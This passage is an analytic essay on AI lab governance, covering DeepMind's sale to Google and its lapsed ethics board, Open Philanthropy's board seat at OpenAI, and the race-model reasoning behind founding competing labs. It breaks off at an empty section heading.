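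1. The safest way to build AGI is for one group of the best researchers to do it together, with care.
2. Such a group needs billions of dollars and a great deal of computing power, and private investors were offering DeepMind nothing close to that.
3. Google would supply both, and would let the laboratory run its own research from London.
4. Google would also accept an ethics board and limits on how it used the technology.

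Therefore DeepMind should sell to Google.

Reports at the time treated the fourth step as a term of the deal. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described the board as a reported condition of the purchase but could not explain what that meant. Neither company published the terms. Later accounts of the sale also mention a promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

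DeepMind's founders had other potential buyers, so they could have turned Google down. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis rejected the offer after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, already an investor, also tried to buy the company. According to the *Book review*, accounts conflict on whether Musk's offer or Google's promised more autonomy, and Hassabis chose Google mainly because its promise of computing power was believable.

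Google had its own reasons to keep the promise of computing power, because the research laboratory it had just bought for hundreds of millions of dollars was worth more with good machines. It had no comparable reason to let outsiders tell it how to use what the laboratory produced. The argument therefore depended on Google keeping the fourth promise after the sale, when DeepMind's founders could no longer refuse to sign and keeping it might cost Google money.

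### What became of the ethics board

Mustafa Suleyman pressed Google hardest for a board to oversee ethics and safety. According to a 2026 summary by Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, the board apparently held one informal meeting in 2015, after which Google and DeepMind more or less abandoned it. Mallaby describes a board gathering at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which is probably the same meeting. The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. They listened to DeepMind's plans, and both were backing OpenAI before the end of the year. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

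In public, DeepMind gave a more reassuring account. At a January 2016 press conference about AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a professional Go player, a reporter asked Hassabis whether he would publish anything about the board. He replied that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well", but that its discussions were confidential because it was internal. A year later The Guardian reported that this was the only on-the-record answer it had received since the sale, despite asking both companies several times. DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

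Hassabis's answer and Kirsch's summary can both be accurate if some internal group existed in early 2016 and then lapsed, but nobody outside could check whether it did. When a board has no formal power, its members' main leverage is to resign publicly and say why, and they lose that leverage if nobody knows who they are.

The board could have failed without any malice at Google. In 2015 DeepMind's programs played Atari games and were learning Go, so a board set up to guard against the misuse of AGI had very little to do, and committees without regular work tend to stop meeting. The board also needed outside members who understood AI and cared about it, and in 2015 many such people were thinking about starting their own laboratories. In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its advisers. Such a unit can publish findings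 that embarrass the company, but it cannot stop the company from releasing a product.

### The failed talks on independence

DeepMind's managers also spent years seeking a legal structure to protect their research from their parent company. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. The founders considered, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

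The plan would have turned influence back into something like control, which was a lot to ask of a company that already owned all the shares. It also fit poorly with the founders' decision to sell, since any ordinary buyer is a single company. They would presumably have answered that the ethics board attached to the sale was supposed to prevent control by a single company, and that they were asking Google to keep that commitment in a different form.

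Google's leadership had changed by then. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was chief executive when it bought DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai took over in 2015. The *Book review* says that Mallaby documents tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017, with Pichai more focused on the near term. Google's founders understood better where AI was heading, but they were no longer active enough in the company to counterbalance him. An understanding between Hassabis and Page could do little for DeepMind once Page had stepped back.

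In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. In 2014 the board had been meant to restrain Google. Suleyman had moved to a job at Google at the end of 2019, so he was no longer at DeepMind to object.

Google could refuse because DeepMind no longer had anything to withhold as a company. In 2014 it could have declined to sell to Google, and it had at least two other bidders. In 2021 Google paid its bills, ran its computers and employed its researchers. The founders could still threaten to resign and take colleagues with them, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how strong that threat can be. But it works best when a rival is ready to hire everyone at once, and carrying it out would have wrecked the laboratory that the sale was meant to secure.

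Hassabis concluded that he had been pursuing the wrong kind of safeguard. He wanted to put the effort that had gone into what he called a "trustless negotiation" into building trust with Google instead. A trustless arrangement, such as an enforceable contract, works even if the parties do not trust each other. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said. OpenAI's experience gives him some support, since its nonprofit had far stronger legal powers than DeepMind ever asked for, yet a dismissal it made was reversed. But trust exists between particular people, so it can end when one of them leaves or changes his mind, and it does not pass to their successors.

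Commercial pressure on DeepMind's relationship with Google increased sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, another review of Mallaby's book, recounts that Pichai declared a "code red" and demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model, which became Gemini. Hassabis accepted this, though he plainly preferred using AI against disease and climate change. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge of both. He gained more authority over AI at Google than he had ever had, but DeepMind lost much of its separateness in exchange. Whether that was a good exchange depends on whether he could refuse Google's demands when it mattered.

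### The Pentagon contract

In 2018, after staff protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that language in February 2025, in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 it signed a deal with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, allowing the military to run Gemini on its classified systems for any lawful purpose.

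Over 580 people at Google, including senior researchers at DeepMind, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Kirsch dismissed the restrictions in the contract as "meaningless weasel words". When a clause permits any lawful use, the limits depend on the law and how the government's lawyers interpret it, so the supplier's principles have little effect.

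Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and described how he had tried to stop the deal. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also proposed a body, led by Dean, to review such uses, but Dean did not push for it. As a last attempt, Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing with it before Google signed.

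Turner also pointed to a 2018 pledge in which Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis says that DeepMind's principles have not changed. His defenders could add that permission for any lawful use does not mean the military has used Gemini to select targets, so the pledge may not strictly have been broken. But Google has removed the 2018 wording from its own principles, and Hassabis put his name to the removal.

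Google may have overruled him, in which case the influence he had traded DeepMind's independence for was too weak to settle a question on which he had taken a public position. Or he may have come to agree that companies like Google should supply the military, in which case he still had influence but no longer wanted to use it as he had in 2014. The second reading reflects less badly on the strategy of building trust, but it offers little comfort to anyone who relied on the terms of the sale, because it means the condition was binding only while he still believed in it.

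Google could have refused, but refusing had consequences. When Anthropic would not drop its own restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed deals similar to Google's. Google is far larger than Anthropic and has other government business to lose. Few people in 2014 would have predicted this particular kind of pressure, but the ethics board was meant for situations in which a profitable or powerful customer wanted something that DeepMind's founders thought dangerous.

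In May 2026 a group of DeepMind's London staff began trying to form a union. Nolan calls this the first formal attempt at a frontier laboratory and traces it to the 2025 change in the principles. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The staff were trying to use employment law to gain some of the leverage that the founders had failed to get through company law.

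### Authority moves from London, or does not

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. He told staff that handing over daily operations would give him time to focus on "the big picture". Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president who reports to Pichai and works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

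Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a small step in a gradual trend. Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that the company remained committed to London, that Hassabis would stay there and was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

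The engineers spoke anonymously at a time of low morale, which may have affected their account. Google's models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and several well-known colleagues had just left. But Google's denial concerns autonomy in research, which it can grant while still making every decision about products and customers. Nobody disputes that the person running DeepMind from day to day now works in California without the title that Hassabis had.

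Hassabis had already been looking for influence elsewhere. In April he said that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered far more than the commercial race, but that DeepMind was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leading laboratories and the Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). He wanted more international cooperation. Later that year he proposed a standards body within the US government. Laboratories would at first submit new models to it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and it could coordinate a slowdown if things became serious enough. The proposal covers every frontier laboratory, including Google's, which a private agreement with one buyer could not have done.

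### What defenders of the sale can say

The sale gave Hassabis what he most wanted from it. Google funded DeepMind's research for more than a decade and largely left the laboratory alone for the first several years. DeepMind produced AlphaGo and then AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It is hard to see who else would have funded that work in 2014, when his investors had lost interest.

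The *Book review* is less sure that the founders had to sell, since OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, though with difficulty. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, because both companies could point to results that did not exist in 2014, some of them DeepMind's own. OpenAI also had to accept Microsoft's money on terms that took away much of its nonprofit's practical control. An independent DeepMind might have had the same quarrel with a different powerful partner.

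The premise that influence would survive the sale was false, but selling may still have been the founders' best option. The conditions attached to the sale did not make it safe. Without relying on them, the founders would have had to compare Google with Facebook, Musk and a smaller independent laboratory on other grounds, such as whose leaders took the risks of AI most seriously. Page had told Musk that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

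### Musk and Tallinn as investors

Some of DeepMind's early investors had also hoped to gain something other than money. Musk said in a June 2014 television interview that he had invested to keep an eye on what was happening in AI, not to make a return. An investment can serve that purpose quite well by giving the investor access to conversations and perhaps some of the company's reports, but it does not give a small shareholder a say in what the company builds or to whom its owners sell it.

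Mallaby reports that Musk boasted to Page about his investment in DeepMind, which possibly prompted Google to buy the company, an outcome Musk disliked. Musk's bid failed, and the sale turned his shares into cash and ended whatever rights came with them. That left him with an invitation to the ethics board's meeting. He strongly disliked Hassabis, and by the end of 2015 he was backing OpenAI instead.

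Jaan Tallinn, who also invested early in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round, became more doubtful about voluntary arrangements. After OpenAI's staff and investors reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023, Tallinn said the episode showed the fragility of governance schemes based on the ideals of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He said the world should not rely on such schemes working as intended. Anthropic, which he had backed two years earlier, depends partly on such a scheme.

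### Open Philanthropy's reasons for buying a seat

Open Philanthropy tried a more formal version of the same idea. OpenAI had first approached it about money for safety research alone. Open Philanthropy answered with a proposal for general support, $30 million over three years, together with a seat on the board for Karnofsky. Its argument was roughly this:

1. Transformative AI could arrive within 20 years, and work on its risks is among the most valuable things a philanthropist can pay for.
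2. A few industrial laboratories will probably shape how it arrives. OpenAI and DeepMind are the leading two.
3. A close partner of such a laboratory can affect how it handles safety and governance.
4. OpenAI shares most of Open Philanthropy's values and is willing to have it as a partner.

Therefore Open Philanthropy should fund OpenAI and join its board.

A board seat carries a vote, which is more than DeepMind's founders had after the sale, but one director cannot decide anything unless others agree. Open Philanthropy expected Karnofsky to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with another director, and to visit about once a week. He planned to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also thought it could introduce OpenAI to groups concerned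 with AI risks, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Several of the benefits Open Philanthropy expected did not depend on influencing OpenAI. It thought that a leading laboratory's interest in safety would make the subject respectable and improve careers in it. It hoped to learn how AI research works and to build relationships with top researchers. Because it found predictions more than ten years ahead nearly impossible, it also valued being close enough to react to events. These benefits could survive a loss of influence. For example, Open Philanthropy would keep what it had learned even after Karnofsky left the board.

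Open Philanthropy had milder reservations. It had disagreed with how OpenAI first talked about risk, especially the emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible. It thought wide distribution might help, but that laboratories might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected some in future because the two organisations had started from different assumptions. It hoped those differences would lead to useful discussion. The write-up describes no way of settling a serious dispute.

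Open Philanthropy did plan a thorough review at the end of the three years, before any renewal, to assess whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks of AI, "and/or" whether the partnership was tangibly helping it to become one. The second criterion was lenient, because OpenAI could have met it in 2020 while doing harm, provided that Open Philanthropy's involvement was making it somewhat better. A stricter question, on a separate list, was whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in what OpenAI did.

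### The end of the seat and the missing review

The grant was a large part of OpenAI's income at first. The nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million that year would have covered about a fifth of it. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's annual payment. By the time the grant payments were due to end in 2020, OpenAI no longer had a pressing need for more.

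Karnofsky kept his board seat after the grant money ran out. He left in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. Staying on the board of a direct competitor would have been awkward. That September Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. She didn't represent Open Philanthropy, but she had similar concerns, and she was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Her departure a few days later removed the last visible trace of Open Philanthropy's influence on the board.

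Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a review of the partnership, and its grants database lists no further grant to OpenAI. It had promised to carry out a review but not to publish it, so it may have done one privately. It may also have felt that there was nothing left to review, since the full assessment was meant to inform a decision on renewal, and by 2020 OpenAI was raising so much money from investors that another charitable grant had little point.

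That would be a reasonable explanation, but the funder had publicly justified the grant by its expected effect on one organisation, and had written down in advance how it would judge that effect. Without the result, outsiders cannot tell whether the funder had the influence it expected for three years, for one or not at all. Other funders considering buying a seat at a laboratory cannot learn from the grant either.

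Karnofsky discussed the grant in general terms in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he rejected the view that OpenAI had been a negative force, calling it highly debatable, and thought the company had set some important precedents.

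### The defence of the grant

Critics often assume that without Open Philanthropy there might have been no OpenAI, or a much weaker one. A defender of the grant, who had reread the 2016 correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%". The defender thought that if Open Philanthropy had refused, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its first donors would have given more. Altman wanted Open Philanthropy involved but was relaxed about the possibility that it would decline.

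The claim that the $30 million hardly mattered is a fairly good answer to the charge that the grant created OpenAI. Whether the grant sped up AI is a separate question. But the claim also weakens the premise that the grant would bring influence, because if OpenAI could easily have done without the money, it could also easily ignore the people who gave it.

A defender can reply that Karnofsky's influence never came from leverage. Directors mostly work by raising questions, asking for information and persuading colleagues who are inclined to listen, and OpenAI's leaders had welcomed him. The same defender said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The defender is also right that it is hard to establish what any one director changes, because board discussions are confidential and a good director may do most by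 stopping a proposal before it reaches a vote, which leaves no public record. Another participant in the discussion recalled hearing from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that the seat had led to positive changes which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing.

Testimony of this kind deserves only a little weight, because it is second-hand, comes from people connected with the organisation that made the grant, and can't be tested by outsiders. The public changes at OpenAI during Karnofsky's time as a director don't settle the matter either. The 2019 structure left the nonprofit's board in charge and capped investors' returns, which someone with his concerns might have argued for, but OpenAI's founders had wanted a nonprofit in charge before he arrived. If he did help to secure those terms, that would be the most valuable result of his board seat, although OpenAI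 gave up the caps six years later.

### How influence decays

In both cases, most of the influence came from a temporary advantage. DeepMind's founders had the most leverage just before they signed the sale agreement, and Open Philanthropy had the most while OpenAI depended on donations. The table lists what each side could rely on.

| Source of influence | DeepMind's founders and Google | Open Philanthropy and OpenAI |
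|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Google needed the founders' agreement to buy the company in 2014, and not afterwards | OpenAI needed its donor's agreement to the grant in 2017. The published terms gave the donor no veto over the 2019 change of structure |
| **Money** | None, because DeepMind depended on Google | $10 million a year for three years. Microsoft's first $1 billion arrived before the last year was over |
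| **Formal position** | An ethics board that apparently met once | One seat on the board, which Karnofsky held until 2021 |
| **Personal ties** | Larry Page was chief executive at the sale. Sundar Pichai replaced him in 2015 | Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both advisers to Open Philanthropy, had left OpenAI by early 2021 |
| **Threat to leave** | The founders could resign, and Google's AI work would continue without them | Open Philanthropy could stop funding OpenAI, which mattered little after 2019 |

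Suppose someone has a 10% chance each year of losing their influence because a contract ends, a friendly executive leaves or the company reorganises. The chance that they still had it would be 73% after three years and 12% after 20. Open Philanthropy justified the size of its grant partly by the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years, but it held a board seat for about four years.

The 10% is invented, and a constant rate is probably too optimistic. An owner has little reason to break a promise about a technology until it becomes valuable, which is also when the promise matters most. Google left DeepMind largely alone while DeepMind was working on Go, and integrated it much more closely once ChatGPT threatened Google's search business. When OpenAI needed donations, it gave Open Philanthropy a board seat, and it found richer backers once its models began to look profitable.

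Early influence can still do lasting good if it changes something that is hard to undo, such as a legal structure, a founding team or a habit of testing models before release. Karnofsky appealed to this idea when he referred to a crucial early time. A defender of the grant should therefore be able to name at least one lasting feature of OpenAI that would have been different without him, even if how he brought it about must stay private, but nobody has done so publicly.

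The alternative is to give enforcement power to someone whose position does not depend on the buyer's goodwill. The attorneys general of Delaware and California extracted terms from OpenAI in 2025 because the law gave them a continuing right to object. DeepMind's founders could have asked for a trust outside Google with a contractual right to block certain uses, or for published terms that would have made a breach obvious. Google might well have refused, leaving the founders to choose between a weaker promise and less computing power. But they were in a position to ask before the sale, when Facebook and Musk were also bidding. By the time they sought a separate legal structure, they had no other buyer to turn to.

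## Expecting competitors not to respond

Musk lost the bidding for DeepMind in 2014 and helped found a competitor, OpenAI, the following year. A competitor did not have to rely on Google's promises, but the case for OpenAI depended on a guess about what Google and any new entrants would do once it existed. In their emails before the launch, the founders wrote a good deal about Google's strength and hardly anything about how Google might react to OpenAI.

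### The counterweight argument

Altman's note to Musk in May 2015 suggested only that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. By December the founders had a fuller argument, spread over emails, the launch announcement and interviews:

1. Google has DeepMind, a great deal of money and many of the best researchers, so it may build AGI first and alone.
2. Whoever controls the only AGI could dominate everyone else.
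3. Many AI systems in many hands are safer than one, because the well-meaning majority can restrain the rest.
4. A nonprofit that publishes its research can recruit people who care about this, keep up with Google and spread the technology.

Therefore founding such a nonprofit makes the world safer.

The third step comes from the journalist Steven Levy's interview with Musk and Altman, which *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes to argue against their reasoning. Musk said that some people want a few AIs and others want many, and that "probably many is good". Altman said that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. The fourth step comes from OpenAI's statement that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

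In a 2023 post quoted by Business Insider, Musk described OpenAI's purpose as a "counterweight to Google". The word suggests a fixed weight on the other side, and the argument assumes that Google would be equally fast, secretive and careful with or without OpenAI. It leaves out later entrants, who could use what OpenAI published or follow its example. It also treats OpenAI's own conduct as fixed, although OpenAI would be under competitive pressure too.

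OpenAI's founders had a partial answer to the concern that Google would speed up in response. Brockman wrote to Musk in November 2015 that he hoped to "enter the field as a neutral group", collaborate widely and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. Google would have had less reason to hurry if it had seen OpenAI as something like a public institute. But OpenAI planned to recruit the researchers Google most wanted, and Musk insisted on announcing a sum that would look serious next to Google's budget.

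### Google and OpenAI react to each other

By Altman's account, DeepMind reacted before OpenAI had launched. On the morning of 11 December 2015, two hours before the announcement, he told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind had been "literally cornering people" at the field's biggest conference. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that the conference was taking place that week. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay immediately. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers.

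Altman was passing on something he had heard, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* says only that DeepMind "seemingly" did not welcome the competition. The pay figures that Brockman collected in February 2016 are firmer evidence. Facebook was paying one engineer $800,000 a year, much of it in shares, and had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million. Google was paying a third person $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. Musk urged higher offers in reply, because without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

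Those salaries show that Facebook and Google were already bidding enormous sums for talent before OpenAI began competing for it. OpenAI was willing to do whatever it took to hire the few dozen people they most wanted to keep.

The cost of computing power rose in a similar way. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest useful cluster of chips had become 10 to 100 times larger, because researchers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips. A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and to increase hardware spending exponentially every year. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras. Within two years of setting out to balance Google in 2015, at least one of the founders was planning to get far ahead of it.

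OpenAI also gave its rivals methods they could use. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had trained simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles with an algorithm OpenAI had published. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that Google could copy any published advance almost at once and run it at a scale OpenAI couldn't afford. If OpenAI could not seriously compete and kept publishing, he wrote, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free".

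In 2018 Brockman complained that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a body in which companies and nonprofits discuss responsible practice, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". If he was right, competition for reputation led to a forum for cooperation, which may have done some good. All these messages come from OpenAI's side of the rivalry, though, and Hassabis might describe his motives differently.

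Google's reaction to OpenAI was modest for seven years. It paid more to keep its staff, but it did not reorganise its AI work around the new competitor until the launch of ChatGPT threatened its business. In that sense the premise held, but only while OpenAI was too weak to matter much. The argument depended on OpenAI becoming strong enough to balance Google without alarming it, and it is hard to see how a company could do both.

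### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI's founding, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what might happen to safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Their model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
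- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

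In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because a rival's AI has the same chance *s* of working but is worth *e* less to it. So the gain is ε*se*/µ. The loss from the extra risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases. If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

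If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, but the smaller its lead over the second team, Δ, the less careful it can be. It chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, overtaking would require the second team to take so many risks that it prefers to lose.

The table applies the formulas to a few cases. The percentages are the risk of disaster.

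| Importance of skill and level of enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 4, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In all these cases five teams are more dangerous than two, and teams that know something about capabilities are more dangerous than teams that know nothing. The effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who call it a curse of too much information. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for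 five.

In this model, a developer with no rivals would take full precautions, since nobody could overtake it. This seems like a strong reason not to have founded OpenAI, but the founders worried less about Google having an accident than about what Google would do with a working AGI. The model represents this worry only as enmity, and the founders' enmity was high. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", and in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman agreed with him that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship".

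With *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the founders would value a world where Google succeeds alone at 0. If they enter a race in which no one knows anyone's capability, they have a 50% chance of winning and, if they win, a 50% chance that their AI works. Entering is worth 0.25 to them, so they should enter. For someone who only wants the AI to work, whoever wins, their entry raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 50%. People who share the model and disagree only about how bad a Google win would be can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

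The percentages are not forecasts, because the model gives the whole prize to whoever is first, assumes that every precaution slows a team down, and leaves out laws, customers and accidents that teams might learn from. In practice, some precautions also improve the product, such as making an AI model follow instructions more reliably. Still, the model shows fairly convincingly that the number of competitors affects how each of them behaves, which the counterweight argument had left out.

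### Bostrom on openness

OpenAI planned to publish its research as well as enter the race. Bostrom asked whether publishing would help in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He separated the control problem (how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) from the political problem (how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good).

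He gave OpenAI some credit on the political problem, because a single developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits if everyone has the same algorithms. But he thought many powerful, independent actors might be unable to solve problems that need coordination. If some future technology, such as an engineered microbe, is much easier to attack with than to defend against, the chance that somebody uses it grows with the number of people who have it.

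Openness looked worse for the control problem. Shared algorithms leave only computing power and data to separate the competitors, so more of them will be near the front in the final stages. Bostrom imagined that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but one in a close race would lose the lead to somebody less careful by doing so. He made the same point about safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can accept the slowdown.

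He also doubted the founders' idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs that different laboratories build from the same published code might share the same flaw. A balance among AIs also wouldn't necessarily protect people. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

Bostrom accepted that publishing early does little harm, since most results would have spread anyway before the final stage. A laboratory could start open and close later, but it would lose one of the main advantages of openness, because a policy it can reverse is not a credible commitment to share advanced AI. OpenAI's founders had privately chosen this course. In the January 2016 email to Musk about sharing less science later, Sutskever called full openness the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The public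 announcement sounded like a promise, but it gave rivals no reason to relax if they guessed the private plan.

He described his analysis as preliminary, and he favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and plans for governance. He also thought that developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to put speed before safety. In the race model, that expectation corresponds to a lower *e*, which OpenAI's founders could have tried to achieve by seeking an agreement with DeepMind.

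### OpenAI stops publishing and others enter

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and most details of its development. Sutskever cited both competition and the danger he had foreseen in 2016. He said of the original policy, "Flat out, we were wrong", arguing that it makes no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI (press report reproduced on downes.ca). He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", because many companies wanted to do the same thing (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

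OpenAI's openness was supposed to balance Google, but the company became less open partly because so many competitors had appeared. OpenAI (2024) argues that it kept the spirit of the plan because "open" always referred to the benefits of AI, and points to a free version of its product that hundreds of millions of people use. Free access does spread the benefits, but someone who can only use OpenAI's model cannot build a rival to it or check how it works, and the founders' third step depended on many people having power.

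The next competitor, Anthropic, was founded by people who left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its direction. At first they tried not to make the race worse. Anthropic had a working version of its model Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but kept it for research and did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. Some early supporters understood that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward, although the company does not appear to have published that as a promise.

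The restraint lasted about a year after that release. In early 2024 Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 at the top of one widely used index of capability. Anthropic can argue that it needed leading products to fund leading research, and that its rivals were already preparing stronger models. Both points may be true, but staying slightly behind was how Anthropic's plan addressed the worry about provoking others, and the company stopped doing so once holding back might have lost it customers and investors.

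Musk used the counterweight argument twice more. When he left OpenAI in 2018, by OpenAI's account, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. He founded xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute. That month he also signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By July, Fortune (2023) described him and Altman as racing each other. Musk now thought that OpenAI, which he had funded as a counterweight, needed one itself. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started another company, Safe Superintelligence.

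Each of these founders could give reasons for distrusting the existing laboratories. Somebody else could give the same reasons for distrusting each new laboratory and starting another, so the reasoning sets no limit on the number of competitors.

### How long a lead now lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024. The median model led for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest run, at just over three months.

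In the race model, the leader can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead, and Bostrom's example called for a six-month pause. A developer in GPT-4's position could have paused that long and stayed ahead, but one with a seven-week lead could not. The field also looks more like the model's case in which all developers know each other's capabilities, since index scores and test results are public.

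The count of 17 probably overstates how fragile a company's position is. A model can lose the lead to a newer model from the same company, as OpenAI's o1-mini did to o1. Some changes are also too small to be sure of. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025 with 144.6 points against 142.7, but their 90% confidence ranges overlap. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company may have a better model in-house for months. Even so, OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro after only 16 days, so a leading company could not assume it had months before a competitor caught up.

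Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. It concluded that companies would find it hard to keep making money from a model whose capability stayed the same, and would have to keep improving their models or sell better services around them.

### The race to the top

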